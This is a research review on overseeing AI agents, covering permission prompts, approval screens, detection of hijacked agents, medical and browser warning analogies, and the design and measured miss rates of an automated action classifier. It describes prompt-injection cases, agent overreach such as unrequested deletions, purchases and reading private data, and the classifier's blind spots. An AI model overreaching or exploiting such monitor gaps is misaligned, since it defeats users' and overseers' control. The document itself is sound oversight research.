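If people tire of prompts, they could decide most permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same scripted day, in which an assistant carried out 18 actions involving an inbox, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance for $12 and a lounge pass for $25, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing publicly that the user was travelling, and reading bank transactions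 and private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group used model triage, in which a language model had judged the actions beforehand, let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

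| Design | Overreach stopped | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model triage | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Participants who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of overreaches. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaches (seven for each of 35 people) led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or two thirds. Participants who saw a prompt for every action approved only 40 per cent of the same overreaches. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaches and the "allow" rules let 15 through, so automatic approval accounts for few of the overreaches that went through.

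Part of the gap in approvals could be a sorting effect, because people firmly opposed to an action could have written "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But sorting can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. For example, the assistant read the bank transactions of 17 of 35 people, compared with 12 of 34 when every action needed approval. Of the 35, ten had ruled it out in advance, two had allowed it in advance, and 23 received a prompt, of whom 15 approved.

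Yan's experiment can't show why people who had chosen "ask" were so ready to say yes. Perhaps writing the rule felt like the careful step, so the prompt seemed a formality. The categories were also coarse. A ban on all spending would block even the airport ride the person had asked for, which makes "ask" look like a sensible compromise. In this scenario, every action that touched private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach. People couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

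After adjustment, the rule writers stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who saw every prompt (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap to model triage was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another concern is that 19 of the 35 rule writers joined in a later recruitment round that filled only their group. When Yan excluded that round, the gap to full prompting grew to 25 points, so the late recruits didn't create it.

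Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 per cent, but when the time spent writing them is included, they saved 13 seconds over full prompting, and the true saving could easily be zero. The set-up time would matter less over weeks of use. Participants reported high control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rule writers and the others, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

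"Overreach" here means an action that went beyond the task, whether or not it caused harm. Thirty of the 34 people who saw every prompt let the assistant ring the airport, and some of them may have liked the idea. Seven allowed the public post about travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the catch rate for full prompting from 60 to 68 per cent. Both methods blocked little legitimate work, as 94.1 per cent of the required actions went ahead with full prompting and 96.9 per cent with model triage.

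### What the screen shows

Some dangerous requests look harmless when a person is asked to approve them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note among the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains the raw invoice rows.

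Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in all. The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence. For example, it showed that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor, and it highlighted the supporting log entries.

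| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time | Comprehension questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

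People approved unsafe actions less than half as often with the fullest screen as with the plainest one. They also approved benign actions less often, by six points, and their median decision took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding facts to the screen rather than from changing how they were arranged.

Hossain and colleagues report intervals only for the last step, which compares the arranged screen with the log. Unsafe approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Benign approvals fell by 1.7 points, with an interval from a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. Only the interval for time saved, about five seconds per decision, excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The fall of 31 points across all four screens is too large to attribute to chance in individual decisions, but it also rests on groups of 20 people.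 Hossain and colleagues write that participants were "assigned" to screens but do not say that the assignment was random.

The arranged screen made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where it might have helped most. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with it, the same number as with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a file's history through several copies.

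Designers have reason to save the full history for actions that would take a long time to undo, because a fuller screen reduces expected loss only when the potential harm is large enough. With the table's times and error rates, a harm of 1,000 minutes and the other values as before, the expected loss per action is 6.18 minutes with the short description, 4.95 with everything blocked and 3.67 with the arranged screen. If the harm is only 100 minutes, the expected loss is 1.23 minutes with the short description and 1.50 with the arranged screen, both more than the 1.00 from allowing everything. The arranged screen becomes better than the short description at a harm of about three hours' work.

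A clearer screen can also make people more confident without improving their performance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in a trace with screenshots. In an early study, people found the trace long and tiresome and missed small but important errors. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence.

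Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged finished answers with both displays, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent with the new display, a difference of two answers in 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in it rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

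With so few people, the size of that rise is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the new display contributed, which is plausible because the display's marks came from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the reader still saw a tick. In the invoice experiment, the arranged screen took its facts from a separate recorder and gave no verdict, and people's confidence tracked their accuracy slightly better with it than with the log. That comparison favors the arranged screen, because everything it stated was true. Nobody has yet tested what reviewers do when such a summary is wrong, which Hossain and colleagues call the necessary next study.

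### Noticing that an agent has turned

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an attacker has taken control of their agent. Each of 303 people used an agent to do three of nine ordinary tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs or managing an inbox. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "unsure" as noticing, which makes the measure lenient.

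Among people who had seen a single notice at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something wrong. Among those who had a small reminder beside every answer, 20.0 per cent did. A third version, which was close to a confirmation, stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output and made the user acknowledge an alert before going on. Only 25.0 per cent of these users noticed anything wrong. Just 2.7 per cent of people with the notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert could say what the attack was.

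The alert worked far better where checking was easy. Noticing rose from 6 per cent with the notice to 40 per cent with the alert in a cover letter task, and from 10 to 50 per cent in a web search task. It reached only 15 per cent in trip planning and email tasks, where a user would have to go through an itinerary or decide whether a message was genuine. The alert makes people stop, but they still need a way to find out what is wrong. Knowing the stakes didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task the most dangerous of the nine but noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks in it.

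The ranking of the three warnings is less certain than the sample size suggests. The paper's text describes random assignment to groups of about 100, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages match the table. With groups of that size, each single-task percentage for the alert is based on about 20 people. Li and colleagues also measured what people noticed, not what they approved, so the percentages don't show how often people would have stopped the agent.

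They found that people who missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning can make users less wary if they take it as a sign that somebody is watching.

Visible failure seems to get people to notice problems in a way that a general call for attention doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes openly failed the available tests, and sometimes contained a defect that those tests didn't reveal. Participants readily found the open failures, but they often missed the silent defects and felt highly confident after running generic checks that could not have exposed them. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, several described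 the same habit, including one who said they ignored most of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

Watching an agent can help people avoid some manipulative web designs but make them more likely to fall for others. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, using methods such as pre-ticked boxes, confusing questions and hidden terms. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent, OpenAI's Operator, doing eight others. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording run, or disagree by skipping the rest.

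People avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often with the agent than alone, 4 equally often and 2 less often. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count includes the 4 ties, in which everyone avoided the manipulation under both conditions. Each avoidance rate is based on about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine percentage points.

The agent itself accounted for much of the success in avoiding manipulation. On its own, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to consult its user on the other five. People overseeing it avoided those same 11 between 91 and 100 per cent of the time. For the five that Operator referred to them, the rate ranged from 25 to 82 per cent. Four of these five rates were still higher than when people worked alone. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes, for example, rose from 33 to 80 per cent.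 The rate was lower for pages that falsely implied that a visitor had to register.

Overseers also noticed manipulation less often. They reported noticing none in 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone, and several admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent picked. Many of their successes came from abandoning a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This tactic is reasonable for a person who is free to abandon the task, but it produces a false positive whenever the agent was right.

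### Asking midway instead of at the end

The timing of confirmations also affects how long a task takes. Many agents work through a long task and ask the user to check only the result, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, and if the work is wrong, the user has to find and correct the first faulty step, and the agent repeats everything from there. Checking less often means fewer interruptions, but it raises both the chance of an error between checks and the amount of work to repeat. The method starts from the final step and works backwards, choosing at each point the next check that minimizes the expected total time.

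In one example, the first two steps of a five-step task each have a 70 per cent chance of success, and the later steps are more reliable. The method checks after each of the early steps and runs the last two without a check between them.

Forty-eight people tried the method with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 or 16 steps, and under the model's assumptions the agent had roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing each one without an error. Checking midway cut the average time for a task by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds. Each check was also 38 per cent quicker, because people had to think only about the latest steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred checking midway, and 77 per cent disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted their work.

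The benefit of midway checks depended on where the mistake fell. When it came early, the checks cut the time taken by about 29 per cent. When it came in the middle, they cut it by about 2 per cent, and when it came late, they increased it by 4.5 per cent because the earlier checks had found nothing. Six of every seven trials contained an error. With an agent that rarely made mistakes, the extra checks could waste more time than they saved.

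Zhou and colleagues measured time lost to ordinary mistakes, not the share of dangerous actions that people stopped. In their model, the only harm from a faulty step is the time it takes to find, correct and repeat it. If the plan included an irreversible step, such as a payment, the same reasoning would put a check just before that step, however reliable the agent had been until then.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

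Four of the experiments' settings give a catch rate for decisions on an agent's actions, and a fifth gives one for its finished answers.

| Experiment | Share of items that were bad | Items per person | What people saw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | More than 50 in long sessions | A permission prompt with the command | 13.6% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 7 in 18 | 18 | A plain description | 59.6% |
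| Hossain and colleagues, plainest screen | Half | 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Half | 12 | The history, arranged by consequence | 75.8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Half | 8 | A finished answer with its trace | 54.2% |

The difficulty of spotting bad requests doesn't explain why people caught more of them in some experiments than in others. Anthropic's testers caught the fewest, even though Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous. The invoice case takes some investigation, but people with the full history caught most requests of that kind.

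The rarity of harmful actions is a more plausible explanation. Someone who approves everything is wrong half the time in the invoice experiment but almost never in a long coding session, where careful reading so rarely catches anything that people have little reason to keep it up. The reviewers with the fullest screen also refused 14 per cent of benign requests, which is tolerable when half of all requests are malicious. In 1,000 actions of which 10 are harmful, the same reviewers would stop about 8 harmful actions and 140 legitimate ones. Few people would keep refusing at that rate once they saw how often they were wrong, and as they relaxed, they would catch fewer harmful actions. The 76 per cent caught in the experiment is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for daily use.

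The available evidence suggests that the number of earlier prompts matters too, but less than one might think. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell over a long session from 17 per cent to less than a third of that. Even the initial 17 per cent was far below any catch rate in the other experiments, in which nobody faced more than 18 prompts.

The experiments also differed in what participants thought their job was. The volunteers in the invoice experiment had nothing to do except approve or deny. Yan's participants had just answered eight questions about whether an assistant should spend, send, delete or read things on its own, which came close to telling them what to look out for. Anthropic's testers believed they were there to code, and the prompts interrupted them. Real users are in much the same position as the testers, except that the files are their own.

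Of these four explanations, only the one about what the screen shows was tested in an experiment that varied it while keeping the task the same. The only evidence for the effect of earlier prompts is a single comparison within one company's test. The evidence for rarity and for people's knowledge of the test comes only from comparing experiments that also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad action.

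A designer could try to make dangerous actions a larger share of the prompts by having an automated check pass only suspicious actions to a person. Yan's triage group is a small test of this idea. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts those participants saw, compared with 7 of 18 for people asked to review every action, but the triage group stopped no more of it. Participants had little time to grow tired in a session of 18 actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight fewer prompts would matter by the end of a working week.

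## Trials of warnings and hard stops in medicine, browsers and cars

Researchers in medicine, web browsing and driving have compared softer and harder versions of the same safeguard on decisions with real consequences. Researchers studying AI agents have rarely done this.

### Prescribing alerts

Hospital ordering software alerts clinicians when a new prescription interacts with another of the patient's drugs. The blood thinner warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested a stronger alert for this pair in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, reported in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*. For one group, the software held the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that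 the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the usual safeguard, which Penn Medicine, the hospitals' operator, describes as an intervention by a pharmacist.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) with the new design and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) with the usual one. After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of them were harmed. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

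Strom called the design a "nearly hard stop", but clinicians could still get the order through, and they reordered within ten minutes of 83 of the 194 alerts. In this report's terms it was a laborious confirmation, so the delays came from friction, not a hard block. The main measure also misses this kind of harm, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success.

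If clinicians with the new alert had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert stopped about 85 additional orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. The trial didn't measure how many of those patients would have bled, so it can't show whether the benefit was worth the delays. Some of the orders were probably right, since about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

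Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert had no measurable benefit over simply showing them one. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied 1,963 clinicians who might prescribe warfarin together with a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller. One group saw a passive alert, a warning in the sense used here, and the other saw an alert that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28 per cent of the passive alerts and 25 per cent of those that required a response. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the required response, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 2.16, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

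The results may have differed because one alert required only a click and the other an awkward certification, but the two trials also involved different drugs. Strom considered the warfarin and antibiotic pair one of very few interactions that research had shown to matter, and clinicians may have taken that alert more seriously for the same reason.

A wider body of evidence favours hard stops. In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, which they defined as alerts that either prevent an action or let it proceed only if a third party overrides them. A soft stop lets the user continue after entering a reason. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies of how care was delivered found an improvement. Only four studies compared hard and soft stops directly. Hard stops did better in three, and the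 two did equally well in the fourth, which looked at renewing orders for physical restraints. An important gap is that none of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

Of the ten studies in the review that reported on users' experience, three found that clinicians disliked the hard stops and worked around them. In one hospital, staff stopped using a note template because it forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy, and the share of notes with that information didn't rise. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay under the threshold that triggered the alert. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when that left contradictory records. False entries are worse than missing ones because the next doctor may rely on them.

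Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had usually involved those staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the acceptance to how rarely the alerts appeared. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication safety bulletin, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in the decision to introduce a hard stop.

Newer work still leaves a gap in the evidence on harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found randomised evidence only for alerts that interrupt the prescriber. The studies of passive alerts it included all reported good results, but none was randomised. The review also cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

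Some recent trials concern the quality of the alert and who receives it. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial in 2022 and 2023 of alerts for mistakes in prescribing newer blood thinners. Incomplete data caused 16 false alerts out of 243 (6.6 per cent), and only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. The trial planned in *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* adds a button that sends the case to a specialist pharmacist, so a doctor who is unsure can do something other than obey or override the alert. There is some reason to expect this to help, because Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) concluded in an earlier review, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most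 successful way to reduce alert fatigue.

### Browser warnings

When a browser detects a possible threat, it fills the window with a page of advice to leave. Browser makers call this page a warning, but it is a confirmation, because the user must choose before the site loads. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did on 25.4 million of these pages in Chrome and Firefox.

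| Reason for the page | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site known to spread malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site known to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Failed certificate check | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate is a file that proves a site's identity to the browser. A failed check may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has set something up wrongly. The lists of malicious sites are almost never mistaken. People heeded warnings based on those lists much more than certificate warnings, which fits the idea from the agent experiments that reviewers stop paying attention when real danger is rare. The two kinds of warning also differed in wording and appearance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability.

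These rates are lower than security specialists had expected from laboratory studies. In one earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53 per cent of 57 participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did so. In another, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Anthropic's paid testers may also have been careless because they were in a test setting.

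Extra clicks made little difference. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users got past it more often. Of the Firefox users who had made two of the three clicks needed to accept a bad certificate, 84 per cent made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then follow through, unless the obstacles become much harder. That would also explain why Strom's awkward certification changed prescriptions but a required response did not.

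Technically skilled users were not always more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8 per cent of Firefox's warnings about password theft, while Windows users clicked through 8.9 per cent. For Chrome's warnings about malicious software, Windows users had the higher rate. Some skilled users may have had good reason to be confident, but using Linux does not protect them from a fake login page.

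Redesigning the warning had a much larger effect than adding clicks. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in simpler language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the risky one behind a link labelled "Advanced". In a field experiment, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9 to 58.3 per cent. The new text in the old layout reached only 32.1 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from the layout. After Chrome adopted the new design, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37 to 62 per cent and was still 61 per cent several months later.

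The new text did not help people understand the danger much better. When asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email or put malicious software on their computer, 49.2 per cent of those who saw the new text chose correctly, about the same as if they had guessed. Felt and colleagues had wanted users to make an informed choice but settled for steering them to the safe one. They also could not tell real attacks from false alarms in their data, so the design may have turned people away from harmless sites as often as it protected them. Some of those people may have opened the site in another browser, which the researchers could not measure directly.

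### How long an exception should last

Once someone has accepted a bad certificate, the browser has to show the warning again at some point. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) randomly assigned Chrome users to six settings and recorded 1.6 million certificate warning pages. They also calculated a regret rate, the share of people who turned back when they again saw a warning they had once overridden.

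| How long Chrome remembered an exception | Pages heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Google chose one week because it was the longest setting that kept the regret rate within five percentage points of the original. In general use, people heeded 71.8 per cent of warnings, and the regret rate was 18.2 per cent.

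This doesn't prove that people became more careful. Akhawe and Felt had given the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits a misconfigured one nine times. This person heeds one warning in ten if the browser warns them on every visit, but one in two if it remembers the exception, though their behaviour is the same. Longer memory raises the percentage by removing repeat warnings that people would have clicked through anyway. It still spares users many pointless interruptions, and the exception expires, which limits the harm from an error.

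Chrome also removed exceptions when the user cleared their browsing history, and removed a site's exception as soon as the site presented a valid certificate. A traveller who clicked through an error on an airport network would therefore see the warning again if the same problem appeared after they had connected safely to the site at home. Many AI agents offer an "always allow" option, which resembles a permanent exception. A permission that expired after a week, or when the project changed, would be closer to Chrome's design.

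Repeating warnings less often may also preserve attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found that visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. A warning that kept changing its appearance held attention better.

The same decline appears in behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students chose Android apps from a store that researchers had built, with instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. They refused 87 per cent of these requests at the start. By the end, those who always saw the same prompt design refused 55 per cent, and those who saw changing designs refused 76 per cent. They had answered only about five prompts a day, more than a third of them risky, so fatigue evidently doesn't require fifty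 prompts in one sitting. However, nothing bad happened to students who accepted a risky app, so they may have learned that mistakes had no consequences.

### Errors that nobody can click through

Browsers also have hard blocks. A site's owner can use a setting called HSTS to make browsers connect only over a valid secure connection. If the certificate check then fails, the browser shows an error with no option to continue. The owner makes this choice in advance and knows whether the site's certificates are in order, which a visitor looking at an error page usually has no way to find out.

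Akhawe and Felt found that 20 per cent of Chrome's certificate errors in 2013 were impossible to bypass, compared with 1 per cent of Firefox's. Chrome came with a list of sites, including PayPal and Twitter, on which users could not bypass these errors. People are probably most careful on such sites, so the click-through rate given above for Chrome leaves out many warnings that users would have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers. The same bias can arise with agents. If a deny rule already stops the most obvious dangers, people will catch a smaller share of what remains, even if they are as attentive as before.

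UC Mini, a mobile browser, blocked every certificate error in early 2016, and Weinberger and Felt note that its users had no way to open a misconfigured site. Most certificate errors are false alarms, so a universal block would mostly stop legitimate visits.

### Speed limiters in cars

Intelligent speed assistance uses a car's satellite position and a digital map to determine the local speed limit. In *Intelligent speed adaptation*, Carsten and Tate (2005) distinguish three forms. The advisory form, which corresponds to a warning, displays the limit. The voluntary form, which corresponds to friction, holds the car to the limit unless the driver turns this control off. The mandatory form, which corresponds to a hard block, holds the car to the limit and doesn't let the driver override it.

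Carsten and Tate predicted that the mandatory form, if fitted to every vehicle in Great Britain, would prevent 20 per cent of injury accidents and 37 per cent of fatal ones. If it also lowered the limit for sharp bends, darkness and bad weather, the figures would be 36 and 59 per cent. They assumed the voluntary form would have half the effect of the mandatory one, because drivers' speeds had changed half as much in their user trials. Without the lower limits, it would prevent about 10 per cent of injury accidents. They assumed the advisory form would move average speeds 40 per cent of the way to the displayed limit.

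All these savings were calculated by a model that converts changes in speed into changes in accidents, not measured from crash counts. Perrett and Stevens, who treated only some accidents as related to speed, had earlier estimated that the most capable system would save 16 per cent of injury accidents instead of 36. The ranking of the three forms is more reliable than the size of any one effect, but it also depends partly on assumptions about how drivers respond.

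The voluntary form has the best evidence from real roads. In British trials from 2004 to 2006, drivers spent one month without the system, four with it and a final month without it. Carsten's *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* reports that the share of distance driven above the limit fell from 40 to 35 per cent on roads with a 30 mph limit, and from 31 to 25 per cent on roads with a 70 mph limit. Most speeding continued, partly because drivers overrode the system and partly because it allowed a small excess before intervening, so these figures aren't override rates.

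The effect on very fast driving was much larger, and Carsten writes that speeds far above the limit became rare. This matters because, in the formulas that Carsten and Tate use, fatal accidents vary with the fourth power of average speed, so a 5 per cent reduction in speed prevents about 19 per cent of them. Friction that tolerates small violations but resists large ones can therefore prevent much of the harm even if most violations continue. An agent's permission system could similarly let single deletions through but hold bulk ones.

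Speeds returned to their old level as soon as the researchers switched the system off. Drivers' stated intention to speed stayed lower, which Carsten compares to a vaccination, but their driving in the final month does little to support that comparison. Drivers rated the system useful throughout. Their satisfaction with it was slightly negative at first and highest after they had lost it. Since every driver could override the system, these ratings don't show whether people would accept a limiter they couldn't override.

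The British project behind Carsten and Tate's predictions recommended compulsory use from 2019. The European Union's rule is milder. Regulation 2019/2144 requires speed assistance in all new cars sold since July 2024, but drivers must be able to exceed the speed it prompts and to switch it off. It comes on again each time the car starts, so a driver who doesn't want it must switch it off for every journey.

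Carsten and Tate also mention a limiter between the voluntary and mandatory forms, which lets drivers exceed the speed limit a certain number of times, for example to overtake. This gives drivers a reason to save their exceptions for when they matter. Similarly, an AI agent's user could be allowed to override a rule against touching shared files a few times a day.

### What carries over to AI agents

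An override is most useful when the person facing the safeguard knows something that the software doesn't. A doctor may know that a patient needs both drugs despite the risk. Someone supervising a coding agent knows what they asked for but may not understand what a command will do, so they are better placed to recognise overreach than technical danger. Exceptions involving technical danger should perhaps require approval from someone with more expertise.

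Strom's trial is a reason to consider heavy friction for a few rare and serious actions, such as deleting branches on a shared server, but not for everyday commands. Its alert appeared 194 times in six months among roughly a thousand clinicians, or about once for every five of them. A developer may answer fifty permission prompts in one session. If each required an inconvenient certification, many developers would probably turn the prompts off or learn to complete the certification without thinking.

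Time pressure also differs. A patient may need a drug within the hour, and an overtaking driver may need to accelerate at once, while many of an agent's tasks can wait. But a driver who hears a speed warning still has time to slow down, while an agent may finish before its user reads the warning.

The fields also differ in who is harmed by a bad decision. People who click through a certificate error mostly risk their own data, while a doctor's mistake harms the patient and a speeding driver endangers others as well. An agent's mistake can harm the user or a colleague, depending on whose files it touches. A colleague's files could be protected as in HSTS, where the site's owner, not the visitor, decides whether exceptions are possible, or as in hospitals, where a third party can release the order. For the branches, this would mean that the colleague whose work is at stake has to agree to the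 deletion. That takes longer than asking the user, and in Philadelphia four patients waited for urgent drugs even though their own clinicians could have released the orders.

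## Tests of automated checks, warnings to agents and sandboxes

An automated check can answer a permission prompt without waiting for the user or a colleague. In Anthropic's comparison of such a check with 1,053 paid testers, the check's catch rate held steady through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. Claude Code offers an automated check in auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex offers one in Auto-review. Both products also use hard blocks, confirmations and a sandbox, so tests of the products measure the combined effect of these safeguards.

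### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first applies the user's rules. An allow rule lets a matching command run, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. The software suspends allow rules broad enough to cover almost any command, because the riskiest commands would otherwise run unchecked. It then lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without further review. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

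The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. It compares the action with the blocking rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so auto mode would stop the branch deletion.

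The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps text planted by an attacker from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and file contents, the classifier got worse at handling overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses of the versions tried, but it led the classifier to block actions the user had plainly requested.

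When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The user can clear most blocks by describing the exact action in a message. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. A message cannot clear blocks in the category that Anthropic's configuration manual calls "hard deny". Its built-in rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The rule stops the agent in auto mode, but the user can still go ahead by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, so for the user it only adds friction.

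The hard-deny rules are sentences that a classifier model interprets, so they work only if it recognises what the agent is doing. A deny rule in the permission settings takes effect before the classifier sees the command and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. But matching a command's text can also fail, since according to the manual an ask rule misses a command written in a different form.

### What the classifier misses

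Anthropic measured auto mode's errors in March 2026 on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaches | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first stage would have blocked, but it also misses more of the harmful ones. The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only overreaches that somebody noticed, because an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it.

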